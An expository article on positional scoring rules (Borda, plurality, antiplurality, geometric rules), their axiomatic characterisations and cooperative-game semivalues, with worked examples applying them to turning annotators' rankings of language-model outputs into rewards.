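# Positional scoring rules as a way to turn rankings into rewards: semivalues, welfare orderings and axioms

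## Rankings, score vectors and reward models

A positional scoring rule combines several people's rankings of the same alternatives into a single ranking. Each alternative earns a fixed number of points for its place in each ranking, and the rule orders the alternatives by their total points. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) lists as examples the Formula 1 championship, where each race result counts as one ranking of the drivers, and the Eurovision Song Contest, where juries and the public provide the rankings. Positional scoring is also relevant to training language models, because developers sometimes ask people to rank several of a model's responses and then turn the rankings into a numerical reward.

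The best-known rule of this kind goes back to Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and engineer. In *On elections by ballot*, a memoir in the Paris Academy of Sciences' volume for 1781, he criticized plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. He imagined 21 electors and three candidates. Candidate A wins with 8 votes, against 7 for B and 6 for C, yet all 13 electors who voted for someone else place A last. Borda proposed that every elector rank all the candidates, giving 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. Under the full rankings in his example, A gets 37 points, B 42 and C 47, which reverses the plurality order.

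### Profiles, score vectors and gaps

Suppose that n voters each rank m alternatives, without ties. The collection of their rankings is a profile. A score vector (s_1, s_2, ..., s_m) lists the points for first place, second place and so on down to last. The points never increase along the list, and s_1 is larger than s_m, since otherwise all alternatives would always tie. If n_k(x) is the number of voters who put alternative x in place k, the total of x is

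S(x) = s_1 n_1(x) + s_2 n_2(x) + ... + s_m n_m(x),

and the positional scoring rule with that score vector orders the alternatives from the highest total to the lowest. Many texts use the rule only to find a winner. Caragiannis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2016), in *Optimizing positional scoring rules for rank aggregation*, take the whole order as the result, and so must anyone who wants a reward for every response and not just for the best one.

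Four kinds of score vector come up often. The last column of the table gives their gaps g_p = s_p − s_(p+1), the differences between the points for neighbouring places.

| Rule | Points | Score vector for m = 4 | Gaps (g_1, g_2, g_3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 for first place, 0 for the rest | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| k-approval | 1 for each of the first k places, 0 below | (1, 1, 0, 0) with k = 2 | (0, 1, 0) |
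| Borda | m − 1 for first place, then one fewer per place | (3, 2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Antiplurality, or veto | 1 for every place except the last | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

Plurality is 1-approval and antiplurality is (m − 1)-approval, so the k-approval rules run from one to the other.

Writers differ over the numbers. Endriss and Fioravanti (2024), in *Voting with Partial Orders*, define antiplurality by −1 point for last place and 0 for all others, and de Borda gave 3, 2, 1 where a modern text has 2, 1, 0. The differences are harmless. Multiply every entry of a score vector by a positive number λ, add a constant t to each, and write S′ for the new totals. Then

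S′(x) = λ S(x) + t n, because x takes exactly one place in each of the n rankings, and so

S′(x) − S′(y) = λ (S(x) − S(y)), which has the same sign as before.

De Borda already knew this. He assigned an unspecified merit to last place and an unspecified step between places, and remarked that one could choose both freely.

What survives of a score vector, then, is its gaps, and of the gaps only their proportions. It helps to write the total in terms of them. Let T_p(x) be the number of voters who place x among their top p alternatives. Each points value s_k equals s_m plus all the gaps from place k downwards, so

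S(x) = n s_m + g_1 T_1(x) + g_2 T_2(x) + ... + g_(m−1) T_(m−1)(x).

The first term is the same for every alternative. In the rest, g_p is the weight on the number of voters with x in their top p. Saari puts the same fact geometrically in the 2008 article *Mathematics and Voting*. Any score vector, once rescaled to run from 1 down to 0, is a weighted average of the k-approval vectors, with the gaps as the weights.

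Formula 1 has changed the points gap between first and second place more than once. According to Grossi's figures, a win earned 9 points and second place 6 from 1961 to 1990, then 10 and 6 until 2002, and 10 and 8 from 2003 to 2008. The gap rose from 3 to 4 and then fell to 2, while the gap between second and third place stayed at 2. These changes can decide a title contest between a driver who wins often but erratically and one who keeps finishing second.

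*Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) also considers lotteries that pick the winner with probability proportional to its points, and these are an exception to the rule about constants. Multiplying the score vector by a positive constant still changes nothing, but adding one draws the probabilities closer together.

### Twelve rankings of four outputs

Suppose a language model produces four outputs, a, b, c and d, for one prompt. Twelve annotators rank them from best to worst. Five give the ranking a b c d, four give b c d a, and three give d c a b. The table shows how often each output takes each place, and its total under four rules.

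| Output | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Plurality | 2-approval | Borda | Antiplurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 18 | 8 |
| b | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 22 | 9 |
| c | 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 19 | 12 |
| d | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 7 |

The three rules each put a different output first on the same twelve rankings. Plurality puts a first, Borda puts b first and c second, and antiplurality puts c first. Output c gets the full 12 points under antiplurality because nobody ranks it last, but it finishes last under plurality with no points because nobody ranks it first.

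The gaps show exactly where one winner gives way to another. With last place worth 0, the totals are

- a: 5 g_1 + 5 g_2 + 8 g_3
- b: 4 g_1 + 9 g_2 + 9 g_3
- c: 7 g_2 + 12 g_3
- d: 3 g_1 + 3 g_2 + 7 g_3

Comparing the lines two at a time shows that a wins alone when g_1 is larger than 4 g_2 + g_3, so the score for first place has to be far above the others. Output c wins alone when 3 g_3 is larger than 4 g_1 + 2 g_2, which requires a heavy penalty on last place. Output b wins in all remaining cases, apart from ties on the two borders. Output d can never win, since each of its coefficients is smaller than the matching one for a, even though seven of the twelve annotators prefer d to a. Four of those seven put d only one place above a, while the other five annotators put a first and d last.

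Across all possible gaps, the four outputs take six different strict orders, far fewer than the maximum. Saari proves that a single profile of n candidates can produce up to (n − 1)(n − 1)! strict orders as the score vector varies, which is 18 for four candidates and more than three million for ten. He also gives an example with only 11 voters and three candidates in which plurality, Borda and 2-approval each elect a different candidate.

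In close contests, the choice of score vector often changes the result, even outside examples constructed to show this. For three candidates and a very large electorate, Saari reports a probability of 0.69 that different score vectors give different results. This figure assumes that the six possible rankings are equally common on average, so it describes close contests. When annotators mostly agree, the choice of rule matters much less.

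### How rankings become rewards

In reinforcement learning a system learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical reward, and Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the reward as what defines the goal of the task. Nobody can write down a formula for the quality of open-ended text, so developers estimate one from human judgements, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare or rank outputs. Developers often break a ranking up into pairs, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note, and a ranking of four outputs contains six. On these data they train a reward model, which gives every output a number, by minimising a training loss that penalises it for scoring a rejected output above a preferred one. They then adjust the language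 model so that its outputs earn a high average reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. If this second step could reach its exact optimum, the new probability of an output y would be proportional to

(old probability of y) × exp(β r(y)),

where r(y) is the reward and the positive number β sets how hard training pushes.

The order of the rewards decides the direction of that push. Of two outputs, the one with the higher reward gains probability relative to the other, however small the difference, so a reward model that ranks the pair wrongly makes the worse output more likely relative to the better one. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a converse in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. If the learned reward keeps the order of the true reward, the optimally trained model earns more true reward on average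 than the starting model, provided that the outputs are not all equally good and the starting model gives each a nonzero probability. The theorem assumes that a true reward exists. No order agrees with all twelve annotators above, so an aggregation rule has to supply one before anybody can check whether a reward model has kept it.

The spacing between rewards is secondary, but it still matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each output's reward is its average Borda points per annotator, about 1.50 for a, 1.83 for b, 1.58 for c and 1.08 for d, and that the language model starts by producing each output a quarter of the time. With β = 1, the formula raises b to 34 per cent and lowers d to 16 per cent. With β = 10, b rises to 89 per cent and d falls to about one chance in two thousand. Multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 10, so a rescaling that could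 never change an election result can change a trained model a great deal. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because the constant cancels out of the probabilities.

The spacing of rewards also affects how fast the language model learns. Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, the share of output pairs they put in the right order, which doesn't measure the distances between rewards. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that if the outputs a language model is likely to produce have nearly equal rewards, training is very slow even when the order is perfect. A less accurate reward model with better separated rewards can then improve the language model faster. Their experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, support this, and since they normalised the rewards first, the effect does not come from the units alone.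 *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) reports significant gains from applying a monotone transformation to the learned reward, which changes the distances but not the order. That evaluation covered helpfulness and harmlessness together, so some of the gain may come from how the two rewards combine.

### Where the points come from

If a score vector's totals were used as rewards, the vector would determine both the order of the alternatives and their relative spacing, but the twelve rankings don't determine which vector to use. De Borda argued for equal steps because an elector who ranks A, B, C gives no reason to think B is closer in merit to A than to C. That seems more a convention than a discovery about what electors think. Armstrong and Mattei start from utilities, which measure how much each voter gains from each alternative. Under their assumptions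 about how utilities vary between voters, a rule achieves the highest expected sum of utilities if the points for place k equal the average utility of the alternative a voter ranks in that place. When utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, this rule is Borda. Caragiannis and colleagues assume that part of the correct ranking is already known and look for the score vector that fits it best. They show that this problem is computationally hard even to approximate closely.

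Each of these answers needs information or an assumption from outside the profile. Two other routes start from more general structures. One treats the alternatives as players in a cooperative game and scores each by what it adds to groups of the others. The other starts from a social welfare ordering, a ranking of lists that record how well off each person is. Which score vectors can each route produce, and which can neither produce? Axioms, general conditions on how a rule should behave, help explain why scoring rules deserve this attention.

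Developers who train a reward model on rankings choose a training loss, usually without specifying a score vector. The loss still turns conflicting rankings into one number per output. The remaining question is whether these numbers order the outputs as some positional scoring rule would and, if so, whether a, b or c gets the highest reward.

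## Axioms that single out the scoring rules

The choice of a particular score vector may be partly a convention, but adding up points for places is better justified. In the 1970s John H. Smith and H. Peyton Young proved that any rule satisfying four general conditions must add up points in this way. The theorem for rules that produce whole rankings is as follows.

A rule that gives every finite electorate a ranking of the alternatives, with ties allowed, satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and continuity if and only if it always orders the alternatives by their total points under a fixed score vector.

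Smith (1973), in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, published the result first. Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, credits Young with a shorter and clearer proof a year later. In 1975 Young proved a counterpart for rules that only choose winners. The original theorem allows more score vectors than the definition above, since the four axioms also admit points that increase towards last place and the constant vector, under which all alternatives tie. A fifth axiom, monotonicity, requires that moving up in someone's ranking never hurt an alternative. Smith shows that it holds exactly when the points never increase towards last place.

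### What each axiom requires

Anonymity means that the result depends only on how many voters submit each ranking. A rule that counts a senior annotator's ranking twice violates anonymity. Neutrality means that renaming the alternatives renames the result in the same way. A rule that keeps the status quo unless two thirds of the voters want a change is not neutral.

Reinforcement concerns two electorates with no voter in common. If both rank x at least as high as y, the merged electorate must too, and it must rank x strictly higher if at least one of them does. Scoring rules satisfy this axiom because an alternative's total score in the merged electorate is the sum of its totals in the two separate ones.

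Continuity limits the influence of small groups. If one electorate places x above y, then enough copies of it, merged with any other fixed electorate, must still place x above y. *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (2017) notes that this axiom is also called the Archimedean property or the overwhelming majority axiom.

Rules with a separate tie-break lack continuity. Suppose plurality decides and Borda points break ties. One annotator ranks four outputs a b c d and another ranks them b c d a. Outputs a and b have one first place each, and b has 5 Borda points against 3 for a, so b comes first. A million copies of this pair give the same result. But if one more annotator ranks the outputs a b c d, a has one more first place than b and wins, however many copies of the pair there are. Young called such rules composite scoring rules and proved that they and the ordinary scoring rules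 are the rules that satisfy the other three axioms.

For rules that choose winners rather than rankings, reinforcement requires that if the sets of winners in two electorates overlap, the winners in the merged electorate are exactly the alternatives in the overlap. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) gives Young's 1975 theorem with the proviso that the pool of potential voters must be infinite, although each electorate is finite. The theorem for winners does not cover second place or below, so anyone who needs a value for every output needs the version for rankings.

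### How the proof works

The proof represents elections geometrically. By anonymity, a profile is a list of m! counts, one for each ranking of the m outputs. With four outputs, the list has 24 entries.

A profile with exactly one voter for each possible ranking stays the same when the alternatives are renamed, so by neutrality all alternatives tie. By reinforcement, adding this profile to any other does not change the result. With four outputs, 23 voters who each hold a different ranking other than a b c d therefore cancel one voter who holds a b c d, so they act like minus one such voter. Merlin uses this to extend the rule to negative counts. Reinforcement also implies that several copies of a profile give the same result as one copy, which extends the rule to fractional counts.

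Now fix two alternatives x and y. By reinforcement, the profiles that place x at least as high as y form a convex cone, a set closed under addition and under multiplication by positive numbers. The profiles that place y at least as high as x form another, and the two cones cover the whole space. A hyperplane separates them. In other words, there is a weight c_R for every ranking R such that x comes above y whenever

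Σ c_R n_R > 0,

where n_R is the number of voters with ranking R, and y comes above x whenever the sum is negative. Continuity forces a tie on the hyperplane itself. If x came strictly first at some point there, enough copies of that profile would have to keep x first after the addition of any other profile, including one that makes the sum negative. Without continuity, a second hyperplane could divide the profiles that the first leaves undecided, then a third, and this is how a composite rule works.

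It remains to show that the weights are differences of points. By neutrality, c_R can depend only on the places of x and y in R, so write it as c(k, l) when x is in place k and y in place l. Let three voters rotate x, y and a third alternative z through places k, l and q, and let them rank everything else alike. Renaming x as y, y as z and z as x leaves this group unchanged, so the three alternatives tie, which means that

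c(k, l) + c(l, q) + c(q, k) = 0.

Swapping x and y reverses the sign of a weight, so c(k, l) = c(k, q) − c(l, q). Using last place, m, as q, we define the points for place k as s_k = c(k, m), with s_m = 0. The weight of a ranking is then the points for x's place minus the points for y's place, and the sum over all voters is x's total points minus y's.

### The Condorcet objection

A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one in a head-to-head majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet, de Borda's contemporary, held that such an alternative should win. The twelve rankings above have no Condorcet winner, because a beats b by 8 to 4, b beats c by 9 to 3, and c beats a by 7 to 5. Even when a Condorcet winner exists, a scoring rule can choose a different alternative.

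Suppose nine voters rank three alternatives. Three rank them a b c, two b a c, two b c a and two c a b.

| Alternative | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Head-to-head results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 4 | 2 | beats b 5–4, beats c 5–4 |
| b | 4 | 3 | 2 | loses to a 4–5, beats c 7–2 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 5 | loses to a 4–5, loses to b 2–7 |

Alternative a is the Condorcet winner, but b has one more first place than a, one fewer second place and the same number of last places, so S(b) − S(a) = g_1. No score vector makes a the sole winner, and every vector that scores first place higher than second puts b ahead.

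The margins can be much larger for a given rule. *Measuring majority power and veto power of voting rules* (Kondratev and Nesterov, 2019) gives an example with 100 voters and four candidates, in which candidate a beats b by 51 to 49 and beats both c and d by 57 to 43. Candidate a is the Condorcet winner but gets 165 Borda points to c's 186, so Borda elects c, whom 57 voters rank below a. Borda can also reject a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first. Kondratev and Nesterov see this as an advantage for minorities, because under Borda a majority finds it comparatively hard to force a win, while a group of voters can fairly easily block the candidates it likes least.

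Defenders of scoring rules have a more direct reply, based on reinforcement. The nine voters can be split into two groups. The first has two voters with each of the rankings a b c, b c a and c a b. The three alternatives rotate through the places, so anonymity and neutrality force a tie. The second group has one voter with a b c and two with b a c. There b beats both rivals, so any rule that always elects Condorcet winners must choose b. By reinforcement, b must then be the only winner among all nine voters, but their Condorcet winner is a. So no anonymous and neutral rule that satisfies reinforcement can always elect the Condorcet winner. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* establishes the same conflict with five voters, so every scoring rule, composite or not, fails to elect the Condorcet winner on some profile of at most five voters.

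On this view, a wins because of six voters whose rankings together give no reason to favour any of the three. A supporter of Condorcet can answer that five of the nine actual voters prefer a to b and that their opinion of c is irrelevant to that comparison, but the nine rankings don't show which side is right.

The reply also depends on what kind of result the rule produces. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements, summed over all voters, and returns all tied rankings. It always puts a Condorcet winner first. For rules that return rankings, reinforcement usually applies only when two electorates share an entire winning ranking. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) warns against confusing this with a stricter condition on individual pairs, which it calls consistency, because Kemeny's rule satisfies only the weaker one. Young and Levenglick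 (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, based their case for Kemeny's rule on the weaker condition.

Of the nine voters, the six in the rotating group produce a tie between the Kemeny rankings a b c, b c a and c a b. The other three produce b a c. The two groups share no ranking, so the weaker axiom doesn't constrain the merged result, which is a b c. Alternative b loses even though it finished first in one group and tied for first in the other. Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022), in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, report that Kemeny's rule also violates the general requirement that an alternative ranked first by two electorates be first when they merge, while plurality, Borda and antiplurality satisfy it. The argument from reinforcement is therefore stronger for someone who cares about single alternatives than for someone who treats the whole ranking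 as one indivisible answer.

### Conditions that lead to Borda

The Smith and Young theorem does not fix the gaps between consecutive scores, so a further axiom is needed to single out a score vector. Borda has attracted the most attention. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (Chebotarev and Shamis, 1997) surveys more than forty characterisations of score-based methods, many of which involve Borda or an extension of it.

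Young's 1974 result for winners combines neutrality and reinforcement with two new axioms, cancellation and faithfulness. Cancellation requires all alternatives to tie whenever, for every pair, equally many voters prefer each member to the other. Faithfulness requires that a lone voter get her first choice. With three alternatives, cancellation makes the gaps between consecutive scores equal. If one voter ranks them a b c and another ranks them c b a, every pair is tied, so all three alternatives must tie. Alternative a receives s_1 + s_3 and b receives 2 s_2, so s_1 − s_2 = s_2 − s_3. Faithfulness then excludes the constant vector and vectors that give more points to lower-ranked alternatives.

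Borda satisfies cancellation with any number of alternatives because an alternative's Borda points from a voter equal the number of alternatives the voter ranks below it. Its total is therefore the number of votes it receives across all its head-to-head contests. In the twelve rankings, b gets 4 votes against a, 9 against c and 9 against d, which add up to its 22 points.

Since this count uses only pairs, it also works when a voter prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Nitzan and Rubinstein proved in 1981 that neutrality, reinforcement, cancellation and a strong form of monotonicity characterise this extended Borda ranking for voters who compare every pair but whose preferences may not be transitive. The strong form requires that when one voter raises an alternative and nothing else changes, that alternative moves ahead of those it was tied with.

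In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025), Maskin arrives at Borda's rule by weakening Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's condition requires the social ranking of x and y to depend only on how each voter ranks those two. Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship satisfies both this condition and a minimal unanimity requirement. Maskin's version lets the social ranking of x and y also depend on how many alternatives each voter places between them, which roughly indicates how strongly the voter prefers one to the other.

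A scoring rule that satisfies the weakened condition must have equal gaps. Suppose g_1 were larger than g_2. If one voter places x first and y second, and another places y second and x third, x comes out ahead. If the first voter then moves the pair down to second and third place and the second voter moves it up to first and second, y comes out ahead. The condition forbids this reversal, because both voters keep the same preference between x and y with nothing in between. Maskin's theorem also covers many rules that are not scoring rules, using further conditions from Arrow, May and Young. He proved it for a continuum of voters, an idealised, infinitely large electorate, and Barokas and Nitzan extended the characterisation to finite societies in 2025, as Fujishige and Nakada (2026) report in *Scoring Rules as Least-Squares Estimators*.

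Endriss and Fioravanti list several axioms that, when added to the four basic ones, single out rules other than Borda. The rule must be plurality if deleting an alternative that everyone ranks below some other one never changes the result, and antiplurality if every minority group must have some veto power.

### Condorcet losers

Borda offers supporters of majority rule a weaker guarantee. It never elects a Condorcet loser, which is an alternative that loses every head-to-head contest, like candidate A in de Borda's example with 21 electors. With n voters and m alternatives, a Condorcet loser receives fewer than n/2 votes in each of its m − 1 contests, so its Borda total is below n(m − 1)/2. This is the average total of all alternatives, and the winner can't be below average. The same calculation puts a Condorcet winner above the average, so it never finishes last. Smith stated that Borda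 is the only scoring rule that never ranks a Condorcet winner last, and Fishburn and Gehrlein stated in 1976 that it is the only one that never elects a Condorcet loser.

Scoring rules other than Borda rarely elect a Condorcet loser. Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, reproduce earlier estimates of how often this happens when a Condorcet loser exists, for three alternatives, 101 voters and points of 1, s_2 and 0. The probability is 4.7 per cent for plurality, 4.5 per cent for antiplurality, and 0.1 per cent when s_2 is 0.4 or 0.6. Rules closer to Borda, where s_2 is 0.5, seem less likely to elect a Condorcet loser.

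A scoring rule with points closer to Borda's elects a Condorcet loser less often on average, but it can still elect one on a profile where a rule further from Borda does not. In their April 2026 article, Doi and Nakamura say that one rule dominates another if the second elects a Condorcet loser on every profile where the first does, and on at least one more. Borda dominates every other scoring rule. They prove that no scoring rule except Borda dominates another, however close its points are to Borda's.

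In a profile from their construction, six voters rank three alternatives y x z, six rank them z x y, and one ranks them y z x. Alternative x loses to y and to z, each time by 7 to 6. With s_2 = 0.6, x gets 7.2 points, y gets 7 and z gets 6.6, so a rule close to Borda elects the Condorcet loser. Plurality gives x no points and elects y. A developer who can't use Borda exactly still lowers the risk of electing a Condorcet loser by choosing a nearby vector, but a distant one will do better in some cases.

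### Geometric scoring rules

Arrow's condition also requires that removing an alternative leave the order of the others unchanged, which scoring rules do not guarantee. In the twelve rankings, Borda orders the outputs b, c, a, d. If d is removed and the points become 2, 1 and 0, a and b tie with 13 and c comes last with 10. Fishburn showed in 1981 that, for strictly decreasing points, removing one alternative can reverse the order of all the others.

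*How should we score athletes and candidates* (Kondratev, Ianovski and Nesterov, 2019) opens with the 2014/15 biathlon season, in which Kaisa Mäkäräinen won a trophy with 348 points to Darya Domracheva's 347. Four years later, an athlete who had placed tenth in one of the races was disqualified for doping. That moved Domracheva from thirteenth to twelfth in the race, which brought her level on points with Mäkäräinen, and the tie-break on race wins favoured her.

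Since no scoring rule is immune to this, they use much weaker conditions. Under independence of unanimous losers, an alternative that everyone ranks last must finish last, and deleting it must not change the order of the rest. Independence of unanimous winners requires that an alternative everyone ranks first finish first, and that deleting it not change the order of the rest. Biathlon points satisfy the first condition, because the organisers drop the lowest scores from the list when there are fewer athletes, but they fail the second. In another event of the 2013/14 season, Gabriela Soukalová won both races, while Nadezhda Skardino had 72 points and Franziska Hildebrand 71. Without Soukalová, Hildebrand would have finished ahead of Skardino, with 77 points to 76.

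Together, the two conditions determine the gaps almost completely. Deleting a unanimous loser leaves the gaps g_1 to g_(m−2) in use, and deleting a unanimous winner leaves g_2 to g_(m−1). Both lists must order m − 1 alternatives in the same way, so they must be proportional. Every gap is therefore the same multiple p of the next one down. With 0 points for last place and 1 for the place above it,

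s_j = 1 + p + p² + ... + p^(m−j−1) for every place j above the last,

and p can be any positive number. Kondratev and colleagues call these the geometric scoring rules, and the same family comes up again as the binomial semivalues of a game built from rankings. Borda is the case p = 1. As p grows without limit, the rule approaches the Olympic medal count, which compares first places and then breaks ties by second places, third places and so on. As p approaches 0, it tends to a mirror image of this, which compares last places first.

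For four outputs, the gaps are proportional to p², p and 1, so the earlier conditions on the twelve rankings become conditions on p alone. Output a wins alone when p² > 4p + 1, or p above about 4.24. Output c wins alone when 4p² + 2p < 3, or p below about 0.65. Output b wins when p is between those values.

Further axioms narrow the choice of p. Reversal symmetry requires that a sole winner not remain the sole winner when every voter's ranking is reversed. Combined with either of the independence conditions, it leaves only Borda. Among geometric rules, only those with p at most 1 never put an alternative first when a majority ranks it last. Even a very large p does not guarantee that an alternative wins when a majority ranks it first. Among scoring rules, with or without tie-breaks, only the medal count guarantees this and also satisfies independence of unanimous winners.

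In 1999 Emilio Alzamora won the 125cc motorcycle title by 227 points to 226 without winning a race. Under every geometric rule with a finite p, some profile has an overall winner who never comes first. Bernie Ecclestone, who ran Formula 1, proposed a medal count to prevent this. However, under a medal count, once a driver has won more than half of the season's races, the remaining races cannot change who is champion.

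## Semivalues and least square values of a cooperative game

The axioms for elections do not determine the gaps between the scores in a score vector. Cooperative game theory has a comparable family of formulas with free weights, which use what groups achieve to assign each member a number. The players here are people who work together, which makes the formulas easier to follow. Later, the players will be ranked alternatives.

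A cooperative game on a set N of m players is a function v that gives every coalition, or subset of N, a number called its worth, with v(∅) = 0. Laruelle and Merlin (2002), in *Different least square values, different rankings*, use the example of a car dealer who wants to promote the best of three salesmen. The worth of a coalition is the number of cars it sells on an average day when nobody else is in the showroom. Alone, Andrew sells 2.8, Robert 1.6 and John 2.6. Andrew and Robert together sell 7.2, Andrew and John 7.0, Robert and John 8.8, and all three 10.

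The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that does not contain i is v(S ∪ i) − v(S), the amount by which i raises the worth of S.

| Salesman | Joining nobody | Joining one colleague | Joining both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew | 2.8 | 5.6 (Robert), 4.4 (John) | 1.2 |
| Robert | 1.6 | 4.4 (Andrew), 6.2 (John) | 3.0 |
| John | 2.6 | 4.2 (Andrew), 7.2 (Robert) | 2.8 |

Andrew sells the most alone, but Robert adds the most when the other two are already working in the showroom. John comes second in both cases and has the highest total in the middle column. Who deserves the promotion depends on how much weight each column should get.

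### The semivalue formula and its axioms

A semivalue gives player i the payoff

φ_i(v) = Σ w_|S| [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S without i,

where |S| is the size of S. The weights w_0, ..., w_(m−1) are non-negative and satisfy

C(m−1, 0) w_0 + C(m−1, 1) w_1 + ... + C(m−1, m−1) w_(m−1) = 1.

Here C(m−1, s) is the number of coalitions of size s that i can join. The weights therefore form a probability distribution over all the coalitions i can join. *Semivalues* (Carreras and Giménez, 2009) describes the payoff as i's expected marginal contribution to a random coalition.

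Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, proved that four axioms characterise this family. The journal version appeared in 1981.

Linearity requires that a player's payoff in the sum of two games be the sum of their payoffs in each. If the dealer also rents out vans, a salesman's payoff for cars and vans together is his payoff for cars plus his payoff for vans. Linearity also requires that multiplying all worths by a constant multiply all payoffs by the same constant. Under symmetry, renaming the players renames the payoffs in the same way. Monotonicity requires that nobody get a negative payoff in a game where a coalition never loses worth by gaining a member. The projection axiom requires that every player get exactly their own worth in an additive game, where a coalition's worth is the sum of its members' individual worths.

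Together with linearity, the last two axioms imply that a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. Suppose i is such a player in a monotonic game v. Let c be an additive game in which i is worth 0 and everyone else is worth the same very large number. Then c − v is also monotonic, so i gets at least 0 in both v and c − v. By linearity, these two payoffs sum to i's payoff in c, which is 0, so both are 0. Any other game in which i adds nothing is the difference between a monotonic game in which i adds nothing and an additive game in which i is worth 0, so i gets 0 there too.

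The formula now follows from the axioms. By linearity, i's payoff is a weighted sum of the worths of all coalitions. For any non-empty coalition S without i, there is a game in which S and S ∪ i are worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. Player i adds nothing in this game, so the weights on v(S) and v(S ∪ i) must sum to 0, and i's payoff is therefore a weighted sum of its marginal contributions. By symmetry, the weights depend only on the size of S. To show that no weight is negative, Dubey and colleagues use the game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it has more than s members and 0 otherwise. This game is monotonic, so each player's payoff, C(m−1, s) w_s, cannot be negative. Finally, in an additive game with v(i) = 1, every marginal contribution of i is 1, so the projection axiom makes the weights sum to 1, as above.

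### What efficiency adds

Lloyd Shapley's value, from 1953, satisfies a further axiom, efficiency, under which the payoffs add up to v(N). Only one semivalue does this. In the sum of all payoffs, the worth of a coalition of size s appears s times with weight w_(s−1), once for each member who could have joined last. It also appears m − s times with weight −w_s, once for each outsider who could join next. Efficiency requires everything except v(N) to cancel, so

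m w_(m−1) = 1, and s w_(s−1) = (m − s) w_s for every s from 1 to m − 1.

With three players, efficiency makes w_2 equal to 1/3, so w_1 is 1/6 and w_0 is 1/3. Without efficiency, the m weights have to satisfy only one equation, so there is a family of values with m − 1 free parameters instead of a single value.

It is natural to require efficiency when the players are dividing up a fixed sum. Dubey and colleagues studied the prospects of playing a particular role in a game, which need not add up to any particular total. Laruelle and Merlin make a similar point about rankings, since a dealer deciding whom to promote doesn't have to divide the ten cars among the salesmen. But without efficiency, the weights need some other justification. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) criticises the use of semivalues to value training data, where the players are pieces of data,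 partly because the choice of weights is arbitrary.

### Shapley, Banzhaf and binomial weights

The table gives four semivalues and the payoffs they assign to the salesmen.

| Semivalue | Weights w_s | For m = 3 | Andrew | Robert | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth alone | 1 for s = 0, otherwise 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Shapley | s! (m−1−s)! / m! | (1/3, 1/6, 1/3) | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
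| Banzhaf | 1/2^(m−1) | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Contribution to everyone else | 1 for s = m − 1, otherwise 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The two extremes, which Guillermo Owen called the dictatorial and marginal indices, rank the salesmen in opposite orders. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both rank John first.

The binomial semivalues connect these extremes. They have weights

w_s = q^s (1−q)^(m−1−s)

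for a number q between 0 and 1. The formula describes a random coalition that every other player joins independently with probability q. At q = 0 nobody else is there, at q = 1 everybody is, and q = 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value, which treats all coalitions as equally likely. Each weight is q/(1−q) times the one before, much as neighbouring gaps have a constant ratio in the geometric scoring rules. Andrew leads for q below 1/9, Robert for q above 5/6 and John in between. Amer and Giménez (2007) give axioms that single out each member of this family.

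The Shapley value is an average of binomial semivalues, though it is not itself binomial if there are at least three players. Suppose each player arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. If i arrives at time q, each of the others is already present with probability q. Averaging i's expected contribution over all arrival times gives the Shapley value.

Dubey and colleagues prove that the same holds for every semivalue defined consistently for all finite groups from an infinite pool of players. Each is an average of binomial semivalues under some probability distribution for q, and different distributions give different semivalues. Consistency means that adding a player who contributes nothing doesn't change anyone else's payoff. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) uses a slightly stronger axiom, in which the added player contributes the same amount c to every coalition,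 receives c, and doesn't change anyone else's payoff. This axiom implies the projection axiom.

There are more semivalues for a fixed number of players than can be extended consistently to larger games. A player who contributes nothing can be in or out of a coalition without affecting anyone else's marginal contribution, so consistency requires each weight w_s for m players to equal the sum w_s + w_(s+1) of the weights for m + 1 players. For three players, the weights (0, 1/2, 0) define a semivalue that counts only a player's contributions to coalitions of one other player. For four players, the two zeros would force all four weights to be 0, so this semivalue has no consistent extension.

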